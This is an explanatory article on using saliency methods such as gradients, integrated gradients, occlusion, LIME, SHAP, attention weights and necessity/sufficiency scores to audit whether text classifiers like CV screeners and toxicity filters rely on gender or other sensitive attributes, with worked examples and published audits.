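# Using saliency explanations to judge whether a text classifier relies on sensitive attributes

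## What it means for a text classifier to rely on a sensitive attribute

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. A CV screener sorts job applications into those to interview and those to reject. A toxicity filter labels online comments as toxic or not toxic, and an emotion recogniser labels a message or a transcript as angry, sad, happy or neutral. These models learn from labelled examples to use whatever helps predict the label. This sometimes includes a sensitive attribute, which is a fact about a person, such as gender, race, religion or health, that the model should not use or reveal.

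Amazon was criticized in 2018 for a CV screener that reportedly relied on applicants' gender. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) recounts that the model had learned from a hiring record in which men did better. Nobody had told the model which applicants were women, but it could tell men's CVs from women's by their wording, such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often.

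Auditors can't find a classifier's reliance on a sensitive attribute by reading its code, because that reliance is encoded in the model's learned parameters. They therefore use saliency explanations, which score each token of the input (a word or piece of a word) by how much it contributed to the prediction. When a classifier rejects an application, a high score on "she" suggests that the classifier relies on gender. Judging that inference requires knowing how text conveys gender and the different things people might mean when they say that a model "uses" it.

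### How an attribute gets into a text

The most obvious way for a text classifier to rely on a sensitive attribute is through identity terms, which are words that name or directly mark the attribute, such as "she" or "Muslim". An auditor can list these words in advance and look for them.

A proxy is a feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute without naming it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore, without names, and made 4,000 variants that differed only in a short closing section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They used large language models to predict each candidate's ethnicity and gender. Every model they tested scored above 0.9 on both, measured by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions. With one model, Gemini 3 Flash, they also removed the hints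 step by step. Its ethnicity predictions depended almost entirely on languages, and without them the score fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Its gender predictions depended on several hints together. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, and rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

An author's style can also reveal the attribute, even in a text that mentions no person or group. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, give the example of a sentiment classifier that labelled a cheerful message positive when it contained "yes" and "going", but negative when it contained "yup" and "goin", forms that African American writers use more often. To study how this happens, they trained a classifier on tweets split evenly between positive and negative and between white and black authors, but 80% of the white authors' tweets were positive, compared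 with 20% of the black authors'. The classifier misclassified 63% of the positive tweets by black authors and 21% of those by white authors.

Whether a text mentions a group is a separate question from whether a member of that group wrote it, and researchers have mostly studied the first. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to convenience, since it is easier to establish what a text is about than who wrote it. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) uses a thought experiment to show why the distinction matters. In an imaginary country, northerners never write the word "northern", and southerners write it only when they complain. A sentiment classifier there correctly learns that "northern" marks a negative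 text. If an engineer takes this for prejudice against northerners and neutralises the word, the classifier will become worse at classifying southerners' texts and no better at classifying northerners' texts.

### Reliance, encoding, leakage and disparity

Four claims about a classifier and an attribute often run together.

A classifier *relies* on gender if changing the signs of gender in the input would change its prediction. An auditor can test this directly with counterfactual substitution, which involves replacing one group's identity terms with another's, such as "she" with "he", leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and comparing the two predictions.

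A classifier *encodes* gender if gender can be predicted from its internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes from a text before it produces an answer. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict gender from those numbers. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, count any result above chance as encoding, and point out that encoding depends on the data used for the test as well as on the model.

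*Attribute leakage* occurs when someone who sees the model's representation, its output or an explanation of that output can infer the sensitive attribute.

*Group disparity* is a difference in accuracy or error rates between groups. One common measure compares true positive rates (TPR). For a CV screener, this is the share of suitable candidates whom it accepts:

GAP = | TPR(women) − TPR(men) |

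Each of the four can hold without the other three, and a few deliberately crude classifiers are enough to show it.

For reliance alone, take a broken screener that accepts a CV containing "she" if the number of words is even, and a CV containing "he" if the number is odd. Swapping the pronoun flips every decision. But if odd and even lengths are equally common among women and men, and have nothing to do with merit, the screener accepts half of each group and makes the same share of mistakes on both. Its verdict tells an onlooker nothing about gender. A probe on the last step of the computation, where only the verdict remains, would find nothing either. (A probe further back would, since the model has to register the pronoun somewhere.)

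Encoding an attribute without using it is a less contrived case. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) works through a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values from them: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The network then multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds them up, so only the middle value reaches the output. A probe would recover k perfectly from the last intermediate value, which the network discards. The output does depend on k, but through the middle value, so a successful probe need not show where the network uses the information. Suppose k stands for the applicant's gender and we drop it from the middle sum. The network then encodes gender perfectly but never uses it, and if the employer sees only the final decision, nobody outside can read it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between probe and model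 a main limitation of probing. It can also occur in real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

As an example of leakage alone, suppose a screener checks applications only for twenty skill words that men and women use equally often. The employer removes the names, colours each word by its saliency score and gives the printout to a hiring committee. "Captain, women's rowing team" appears without colour because its score is zero. The committee still learns the applicant's gender from the explanation, although the model neither used nor stored it.

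Disparity alone can come from plain arithmetic. Say an emotion recogniser flags a writer as distressed whenever the word "tired" appears. A fifth of younger writers and a fifth of older writers use the word, and all of them are in fact distressed. Among the young that is everyone in distress. Among the old, two fifths are in distress, so the recogniser finds only half of them. It does not register age and its output does not reveal age, yet it fails one group. Parikh and colleagues cite the general rule: if a classifier selects the same share of both groups, its two error rates must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates,

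e₀ + e₁ ≥ | π₀ − π₁ |

where e is a group's error rate and π the share of the group that truly belongs in the positive class. Here the errors are 0 and 0.2, exactly the minimum.

The same researchers tried removing group information from models. On one benchmark, a table of personal data called Dutch, the best probe's score fell from 0.77 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, while the gap in error rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Their data were tables and chest X-rays, but the inequality holds for any classifier, including text classifiers.

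Among text classifiers too, the model that encodes a sensitive attribute more strongly can have the smaller disparity between groups. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of training a model to recognise the sentiment of tweets in African American and Standard American English. From an ordinary model's representation, an attacker could identify the tweet author's group 88% of the time, and the gap in true positive rates between groups was 39 points. When another model received the author's group as an extra input, the attacker's success rate rose to 100%, but the gap shrank to 10 points.

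### One word list, two audits

Whether a screening classifier uses gender is a fairness question, while whether an attacker could infer an applicant's gender is a privacy question, and the two need different evidence. To test fairness, an auditor has to change the gendered words in the text and see whether the classifier's decision changes. Testing privacy requires training an attacker to guess the attribute and measuring how often it succeeds on people it has not seen before. Adding up the saliency scores on a list of gendered words does neither, though the sum can be mistaken for an answer to both questions because an attacker would start with the same words.

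Whether a CV screener relies on gendered words is a separate question from whether deleting those words would hide the applicant's gender. A screener may score a CV much lower for containing "waitress", even though the word is so rare that deleting it would protect almost nobody's privacy. A screener may also give no weight to any word on a list of gendered words while the rest of the CV still reveals the applicant's gender.

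Parasurama and Sedoc measured how well models could infer gender from CVs after explicit cues were removed. They had 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms, and they paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills so that occupation alone would not reveal gender. They used the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random man's CV as more male than a random woman's; 0.5 is guessing. A simple word-counting model scored 0.85 on the full texts, 0.78 without names and contact details, and 0.75 when hobbies and words like "salesman" were also removed. A larger neural network scored 0.82 on the same stripped texts. The researchers then used saliency scores to find and delete the words that most helped this network. It still scored 0.78 after 2,000 deletions, and came close to guessing, at 0.54, only after 40,000. They never retrained the network on the shortened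 texts, however, and a newly trained model might have scored higher. A list of a few hundred words can therefore show whether a screener penalises those words, but not that gender is hidden from it.

Some words that reveal a person's gender are ones few people would think to list as gendered. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German CVs from identical profiles under male and female names, then removed the names and neutralised the gendered word forms. A simple classifier could still tell whether a CV had been written under a man's or a woman's name, with 83% accuracy for CVs by GPT-4o-mini and 88% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its accuracy was close to chance when predicting whether the name was German or Turkish. The most reliable clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models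 wrote more often for women. The researchers note that being able to recover gender from a CV is not direct evidence of discriminatory hiring, because that depends on how the screening system uses the information.

The guessing test alone could not show that the models relied on a proxy. In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues asked 18 language models to choose between each marked CV and its unmarked twin. If the models had ignored the markers, all eight combinations of ethnicity and gender would have fared alike. Instead, CVs with the markers of Chinese men ranked highest, averaging 1.32 out of 8, and those with Indian markers ranked lowest, at about 6.6. The researchers concede that a robotics club can indicate skill as well as gender. But they also tested four models on CVs that differed only in the stated language, for jobs that did not ask for a particular one. All four most often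 chose the version that listed Chinese, which is evidence that they relied on a proxy.

In privacy research, "leakage" can also mean leakage of training data, which exposes people whose texts were used to build the classifier. Attribute leakage exposes the person whose text is being classified. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (Elmahdy, Inan and Sim, 2022) studied training-data leakage by planting marked sentences in a training set. It then tried, with some success, to recover missing words from those sentences using the probability that the trained model gave the correct class label. A classifier's result on this test doesn't show whether it reveals the gender of new applicants.

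### Procedural and outcome fairness

Reliance and disparity correspond to procedural and outcome fairness, respectively. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, which for a classifier means which inputs it uses, while outcome fairness concerns who gets which result. Balkır and colleagues illustrate the difference with a CV sorter. An employer concerned with outcomes would check that men and women have the same acceptance rates, or that the sorter is equally accurate for both. An employer concerned with procedure would check that the sorter uses skills and not names and pronouns.

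Equal treatment and equal outcomes do not guarantee each other. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but it weighs debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. Parikh and colleagues note that a model whose output never changes when only the attribute changes can still give groups different results, if what it predicts is more common in one of them.

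Efforts to improve one kind of fairness can work against the other. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that training for procedural fairness made outcomes fairer too, but training for equal outcomes led the model to favour the disadvantaged group to offset the bias in its data. Whether this preference corrects an unfairness or adds another is a moral question that measurement can't answer.

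Saliency scores provide direct evidence only about procedure. Each score describes how much one word contributed to one prediction. It doesn't include the correct answer or a comparison between groups, so even with perfectly accurate scores, an employer could not work out how many good candidates the screener turns away, or whether more of them are women than men. The link to procedure is close enough that *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) builds its measure of group procedural fairness from such scores.

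Some critics think this idea of procedure is too narrow. Balkır and colleagues observe that, without a better definition, people mostly check whether a model uses words explicitly tied to a group. The ideal behind that check is a "colourblind" model, which they suspect has the same faults as the older, much criticised practice of deleting the attribute from the data. Xiang and Raji, as described in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), make a broader criticism. They argue that procedural justice in the legal sense concerns the rules and the whole process around a decision, so an audit should cover the system that contains the algorithm and how people use it.

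In practice, a reader may also lack the knowledge needed to interpret an explanation. Balkır and colleagues mention hate speech filters that wrongly flag posts in which members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves. The explanation for such a post would highlight the slur, and a reader who does not know the usage would think that was a good reason to flag the post.

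## How saliency scores are calculated and read as reliance

As Balkır and colleagues describe in their review, saliency methods are based on the assumption that the more a token matters to a prediction, the more removing or altering it should change the output. But there are many ways to remove or alter a token, and they can give the same token in the same text very different scores.

A small example shows how. Suppose a CV screener computes a rejection score

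f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the CV contains "she" and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ is the same for "maternity". The score is 1 if either word appears, and the other word then adds nothing. This screener relies on gender: replacing "she" with "he" and "maternity" with "paternity" takes the score from 1 to 0.

### Methods that use gradients

A neural text classifier first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. The gradient tells how fast the score changes when one nudges each of those numbers:

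gᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients in this way to highlight the parts of an image that mattered for a class.

In a text, gᵢ has as many entries as the embedding, so an auditor has to reduce it to one number per token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways to do this: the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) and the mean. If the gradient is (3, −4), the L2 norm is 5, the L1 norm is 7 and the mean is −0.5. The norms are never negative, so they show that a word matters but not which class it favours. The mean has a sign, but large positive and negative entries can cancel out.

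The screener represents each word as a single number, and the gradient for "she" is 1 − x₂, where x₂ is the number for "maternity". The gradient is 1 if "she" is the only cue. It is 0 if "maternity" also appears, because "maternity" alone already brings the score to its maximum.

The gradient only describes tiny nudges, and a slightly nudged "she" isn't a word. *Gradient times input* multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

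sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate assumes the slope at the current text stays constant. It has a sign, but it is zero wherever the slope is zero, so "she" still gets 0 next to "maternity" and 1 on its own.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, looks at the slope along the whole way instead of at the end. The auditor picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves from it to the real text in a straight line, averaging the gradient along the way:

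IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A computer typically approximates the integral using 20 to 300 points. The token scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

For the screener, the baseline contains neither word. When the CV contains both "she" and "maternity", x₁ and x₂ rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "she" falls from 1 to 0 along the way and averages 0.5, so "she" has a score of 0.5, and "maternity" has the other 0.5. When the CV contains only "she", x₂ stays at 0 and the gradient for "she" stays at 1, so "she" has a score of 1.

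DeepLIFT, a related method, also needs a reference input. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on the reference and passes the differences back to the tokens layer by layer. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, motivate it with a network much like the screener, in which the output rises with the sum of two inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero and setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, but DeepLIFT gives each input half the credit. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method, also works backwards from the output. Shrikumar and colleagues note that its original rules amount to gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor and adjustments for numerical stability.

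All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so an auditor who can only submit texts and see the predictions cannot use them.

### Methods that remove words

*Occlusion* requires only the model's outputs. It removes one token, runs the classifier again and records the drop:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Zeiler and Fergus covered up parts of images to see which ones a classifier depended on (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did the same with words (*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, 2016), measuring how much erasing a word changed the log-likelihood of the correct label. If erasing a word made the correct label more likely, they took this as a sign that the model was giving the word too much weight.

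When a CV contains both "she" and "maternity", removing either word alone leaves the rejection score at 1, so occlusion gives each word a score of 0. In a CV without "maternity", "she" gets 1. Li and colleagues also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. For a CV with both cues, that set would be "she" and "maternity" together, which removing one word at a time can't reveal.

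*LIME*, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many words at once and works out afterwards what each contributed. For text, it goes as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text with different words missing. As *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) explains, the program picks a random number of distinct words and replaces every occurrence of them with a placeholder for unknown words. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives the default as 5,000 copies.
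2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give copies that are closer to the original more weight.
4. Fit a linear formula, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …, that predicts the classifier's score from which words remain. Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it isn't. The fit minimises the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))², usually with a penalty that keeps the formula simple.

The coefficient φᵢ is the word's saliency score. All occurrences of a word share one score, so a CV containing "she" five times gets one score for "she", whereas a gradient method would give five.

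In the screener example, a CV with both cues has four possible versions, containing both words, only "she", only "maternity", or neither. Their rejection scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and no linear formula fits all four. If the versions count equally, the best fit without a penalty is 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so "she" gets 0.5. If each missing word halves a version's weight, "she" gets 0.33. The equal-weight formula also predicts 1.25 for the original CV, whose actual score is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is far from linear even close to the text being explained. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and reporting that to the user.

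LIME can reveal when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words LIME ranked highest for one post included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

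*SHAP*, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words. Imagine adding them to an empty text one at a time and noting how much the score rises when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order:

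φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of words that excludes word i, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the M words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

When a CV contains both "she" and "maternity", the two cues can be added in either order. "She" raises the score from 0 to 1 if it is added first and leaves it unchanged if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.5. When "she" is the only cue, it contributes 1 regardless of order.

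A text of 20 words already has over a million subsets, so programs approximate. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a linear formula as LIME does, but sets the weights so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of M words gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. In a ten-word text, a copy with one word left, or with nine, has a weight of 0.1. A copy with five words left has a seventieth of that. The full text and the empty text get infinite weight, which forces the formula to fit them exactly.

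The formula doesn't define what it means for a word to be absent. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, v(S) is the average score over inputs that contain the words in S, weighted by how likely each input is. Since this is hard to compute, they suggest treating the words as independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two calculations give the same value only if the features are independent, which words are not.

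The difference matters for an audit because the version that follows the definition can give a positive score to a word that the model does not use. For example, if another screener uses only "maternity", so f = x₂, and half of all CVs contain both words while half contain neither, the independent version gives "she" 0 and "maternity" 0.5 for a CV with both. The version that follows the definition gives each word 0.25, because once you know that "she" is in the CV, you also know that "maternity" is.

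### Attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers, in which the model builds a new representation of a token by taking a weighted average over the tokens in the text. The weights are

aᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

where rᵢ is a relevance score that the model computes for token i. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so it is tempting to read them as importance. To use them, an auditor needs a model that has attention and must be able to look inside it. A model such as BERT, a widely used text encoder, also has many sets of these weights, so the auditor has to choose one or combine them. Attention rollout and attention flow are two ways to combine them across layers.

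Attention weights show where the model gathers information, but not what it does with it. The screener's formula doesn't determine these weights. Suppose the screener's last step averages one value per word, weighted by attention, and "she" and "maternity" both have the value 1. Suppose also that all the attention goes to these two words whenever either appears. Then a 50–50 split and a 99–1 split both give an average of 1. Two screeners could therefore make identical decisions on every CV, even if one gave "she" a weight of 0.99 and the other gave it 0.01 when both words appear. Balkır and colleagues report a heated debate about whether attention is a valid explanation of single predictions.

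### Different scores without any mistake

| Method | What the score measures | Access needed | "She" with "maternity" | "She" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output at this text | Internals | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | Estimated drop if the embedding went to zero | Internals | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise from the baseline to the text | Internals | 0.5 | 1 |
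| Occlusion | Drop when this word alone is missing | Outputs | 0 | 1 |
| LIME | Weight of the word in a linear fit to damaged copies | Outputs | 0.33 or 0.5, depending on the weighting | 1 |
| SHAP | Average rise when the word joins the others | Outputs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attention | Share of the model's averaging | Internals | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |

Both scores are correct. "She" and "maternity" are redundant, so either word alone is enough for the screener to reject the applicant. Occlusion gives "she" a 0 because the applicant would still be rejected if only that word were deleted. The Shapley value is 0.5 because the two words together raise the score by 1 and are interchangeable, so they split the credit equally. It would be a mistake to read the 0 as "this screener doesn't use gender". A CV written by a woman is likely to contain several signs of gender, so this kind of redundancy could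 be common.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value, and so limits the output, along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. The researchers consider the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

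Saliency methods disagree just as sharply on real classifiers. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the L2 norm of the gradient ranked the token "eastwood" highest, integrated gradients ranked it in the middle, and gradient times input and LIME ranked it last. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names wouldn't know what to conclude from these rankings.

Computing time and memory also affect which method people use. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) timed the methods on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. The plain gradient took 0.24 seconds per text, Kernel SHAP 1.4, integrated gradients 1.8 and occlusion 4.2. Integrated gradients also needed about five times as much memory as the plain gradient.

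### From token scores to a verdict

An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on gender needs more than a coloured text. Wang and colleagues use a measure they call *sensitive token reliance*. They start from a list of identity terms, find those terms in the text, and keep the score that is furthest from zero:

reliance(x, c) = aⱼ, for the identity term j with the largest |aⱼ|

where aⱼ is the saliency score of token j for class c. In a comment where "she" scores 0.2, "her" −0.3 and "woman" 0.1, the reliance is −0.3. To compare whole models, they drop the sign and average over a few hundred comments.

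An average of 0.3 is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the scores of other words or of another model. Suppose the word "unemployed" adds 0.4 to the CV screener's rejection score wherever it appears. All the methods except attention would give it 0.4, ignoring LIME's penalty. Suppose also that the audit uses 100 CVs by women, 80 with both "she" and "maternity" and 20 with only "she". Under occlusion the average reliance is 0.2, half the score of "unemployed", and the auditor might report that gender plays a minor role. Under SHAP the average is 0.6 for the same screener and CVs, which makes gender look more important than unemployment.

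The choice of method is only one of several that can tip the verdict.

If the word list has "she" but not "maternity", a CV whose only cue is "maternity" gets no reliance score. If the list has both words, the 80 CVs with both cues keep the same scores as long as the auditor uses only the largest word score in each CV. Adding up the word scores instead would give each of these CVs 1 under SHAP and still 0 under occlusion. Wang and colleagues took their word lists from earlier research and left out comments with slurs, since a slur can be a fair reason to call a comment toxic. They also tried the sum and the average in place of the largest score and got similar results on their data.

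The signed scores for "she" can average zero if the word helps applicants in half of the texts and hurts them in the other half. Absolute scores avoid this, but they don't show whether the word helps or hurts. Signed scores can also cancel across words, as in the comment above, where the three scores add up to exactly zero although every word had an effect.

Saliency scores can measure a word's effect on either the classifier's probability or its logit, the unbounded number that most classifiers convert into a probability. An identity term that adds 1 to the logit raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62 when the classifier is undecided, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 when it is confident. Occlusion scores based on probabilities therefore make identity terms seem to have almost no effect in texts the classifier is confident about. Logits avoid this, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)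 points out in a discussion of LIME that they are further removed from the final decision. For plain gradients in a two-class classifier, switching between logits and probabilities multiplies every score in a text by the same factor, which keeps the ranking of the words but changes the text's weight in an average over the dataset.

Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline, which is the input the auditor compares the text with. For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest embeddings made up of zeros, and Bastings and colleagues also tried the embeddings of placeholders for unknown, masked and padding tokens. For a CV that contains both "she" and "maternity", the score of "she" drops from 0.5 to 0 if the baseline already contains "maternity". Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking what one wants to measure differences against. In a gender audit, a natural answer is the same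 text with "he" in place of "she". By completeness, the scores of the swapped words then add up to the difference between the two predictions. These scores can be quite different from those measured against zeros. For example, if a classifier treats any pronoun as a sign of informal writing and adds 0.3 for it, "she" would score 0.3 against an empty baseline and 0 against "he". Only the second score is relevant to whether the classifier treats women and men differently.

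Comparing raw gradients between two models can be misleading because gradients depend on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling all of a model's embeddings and halving the weights applied to them leaves its predictions unchanged but halves its gradients, so the altered model would seem to rely on gender half as much. Gradient times input would not change, because the larger embeddings offset the smaller gradients. Dividing each score by the total for the text also removes the difference in scale, but it makes a word's score depend on how much the other words matter. Wang and colleagues tried normalised scores and found that raw ones worked best for spotting biased predictions within a model.

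Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that studies should state them along with the scores. These include what it means for a feature to be absent, what the reference input is, which path leads from the reference to the actual input, how the method perturbs the input, and which rule divides the credit inside the network. An audit would also have to state its word list and how it combines the scores.

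### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a second screener rejects a CV only if it contains both "she" and "maternity", so f = x₁x₂. For a CV with both words, Shapley values and integrated gradients each give "she" a score of 0.5, the same as for the first screener, where either word was enough. Yet the two screeners would treat most women differently, because the first rejects every CV that says "she" and the second rejects only those that also mention maternity.

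*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single score with two. A word is *necessary* to the extent that changing it changes the prediction, and *sufficient* to the extent that keeping it preserves the prediction when the rest of the text changes. For example, "she" is sufficient but not necessary in the screener where either word is enough, and necessary but not sufficient in the one that needs both.

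Formally, let y be the predicted class, y′ the other class, and c a text similar to the original:

necessity = P( f(c with the word replaced) = y′, given that c contains the word and f(c) = y )

sufficiency = P( f(c with the word put in) = y, given that c lacks the word and f(c) = y′ )

The researchers estimate necessity and sufficiency by rewriting parts of the text. To estimate the necessity of "women" in "I hate women", they blank out random sets of words that include "women", let a language model fill the gaps, and measure how much the classifier's output changes on average. They give more weight to rewrites that replace few words. For sufficiency, they keep "women" and rewrite other words, giving more weight to rewrites that leave little else of the original. Each word takes part in about 100 rewrites on average. The method needs only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, but it takes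 a lot of computation.

A language model fills the gaps left by removed words because a text with gaps is unlike the classifier's training data, so the gaps themselves might change the prediction. The language model was trained only on harmless comments, because one trained on all kinds of comments might complete a sentence about women with something hateful. The classifier would then correctly flag the sentence, and "women" would wrongly appear sufficient for that prediction. Anyone can read the rewrites, which include sentences like "I hate surprises", to check whether the test was reasonable. Their quality is mixed and tends to get worse as the number of gaps grows.

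The right scores depend on the task. Hate speech has to target a protected group, and "I hate oranges" doesn't, so a good hate speech classifier should give "women" high necessity in "I hate women". Sufficiency should be low, since mentioning women isn't hateful. High sufficiency suggests the classifier will flag harmless comments about the group. Low necessity suggests it reacts to angry language regardless of the target. In a CV screener, "she" should be neither necessary nor sufficient for a rejection.

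Balkır and colleagues calculated these scores for six classifiers on HateCheck, a set of hand-written test sentences. One classifier, trained to detect hate speech on Twitter, correctly flagged "These women disgust me so much" and the same sentence about Muslims. In the first sentence, "women" had a sufficiency of 0.3 and "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96. In the second, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1, meaning the word was enough by itself for the classifier to flag the sentence, while "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.2, meaning it hardly affected the result.

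The pair of scores can also separate classifiers that have similar values on a single score. Two of the six, both trained to detect abusive language, had average SHAP scores of 0.39 and 0.37 for "Muslims" in hateful sentences, but the word's sufficiency was 0.82 in the first and 0.41 in the second. When Balkır and colleagues gave them neutral and friendly sentences about Muslims, the first classifier flagged 78% as abusive and the second 22%.

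## Audits of trained classifiers

### Guessing occupations from biographies

An influential early audit used attention weights. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web that each named the person's job in the first sentence. They removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict from the rest which of 28 occupations the person had. Recruiters might use such a model to find candidates, so a surgeon misclassified as a nurse could miss a job offer.

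One model, which used only word counts, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model correctly identified. In general, the smaller the share of women in an occupation, the less often the model recognised them compared with the men.

To test for reliance on gender, the researchers removed first names and swapped words like "she" and "he". This changed the word-counting model's predictions for 5.5% of the biographies, compared with 12.2% for a model that averaged word embeddings and 4.6% for a neural network with an attention layer. All three models therefore relied on explicit gender words for at least some biographies.

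They then deleted first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and trained the models again. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps between women and men shrank, but the gaps remained large in some occupations. For the word-counting model, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. A neural network trained to guess gender from the shortened biographies was still right 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

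De-Arteaga and colleagues used attention to look for the words responsible. In the gender-guessing network, the words that received the most total attention were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They then checked how much weight the occupation network gave these words. "Women" got more weight for every occupation when they trained the network without explicit gender words, and they concluded that the word was serving as a proxy for gender.

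That is plausible, but the attention weights don't establish it. They add up to 1 in each text, so deleting some words raises the average weight of the rest. In a biography of 72 tokens, the median length, deleting six would raise it by about 9%. To rule this out, one would have to check that "women" gained more weight than neutral words. The weights were also a poor indicator of disparity, since the network gave "women" some weight even in occupations with little or no disparity.

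### Letting saliency find the words

Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, start without a word list. Their system uses saliency to find the most influential words, then asks which of them refer to a sensitive attribute. It has three steps:

1. The *explainer* runs the classifier on a collection of texts, scores every word in every text, and averages each word's scores over all its occurrences. Averaging allows rare words to rank high.
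2. The *identifier* takes the top words, usually 400, and asks whether each refers to one of the nine characteristics protected by the UK Equality Act, such as race, age or religion. Crowdworkers or a language model can answer.
3. The *moderator* changes the training data so that a new classifier will learn less from the words identified. It can delete the sentences that contain them, delete only the words, or replace them with similar or more general ones.

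Greco and colleagues used saliency explanations to check whether a BERT classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments relied on sensitive attributes. Of the 400 most influential words, 307 (77%) were the same under SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP took about 30 seconds per text and integrated gradients about 0.2, so the researchers used integrated gradients from then on. Deleting the top words under either method from the test comments made the classifier much less accurate. This shows that the lists contained words that mattered to the classifier, but not that the identity terms among them did.

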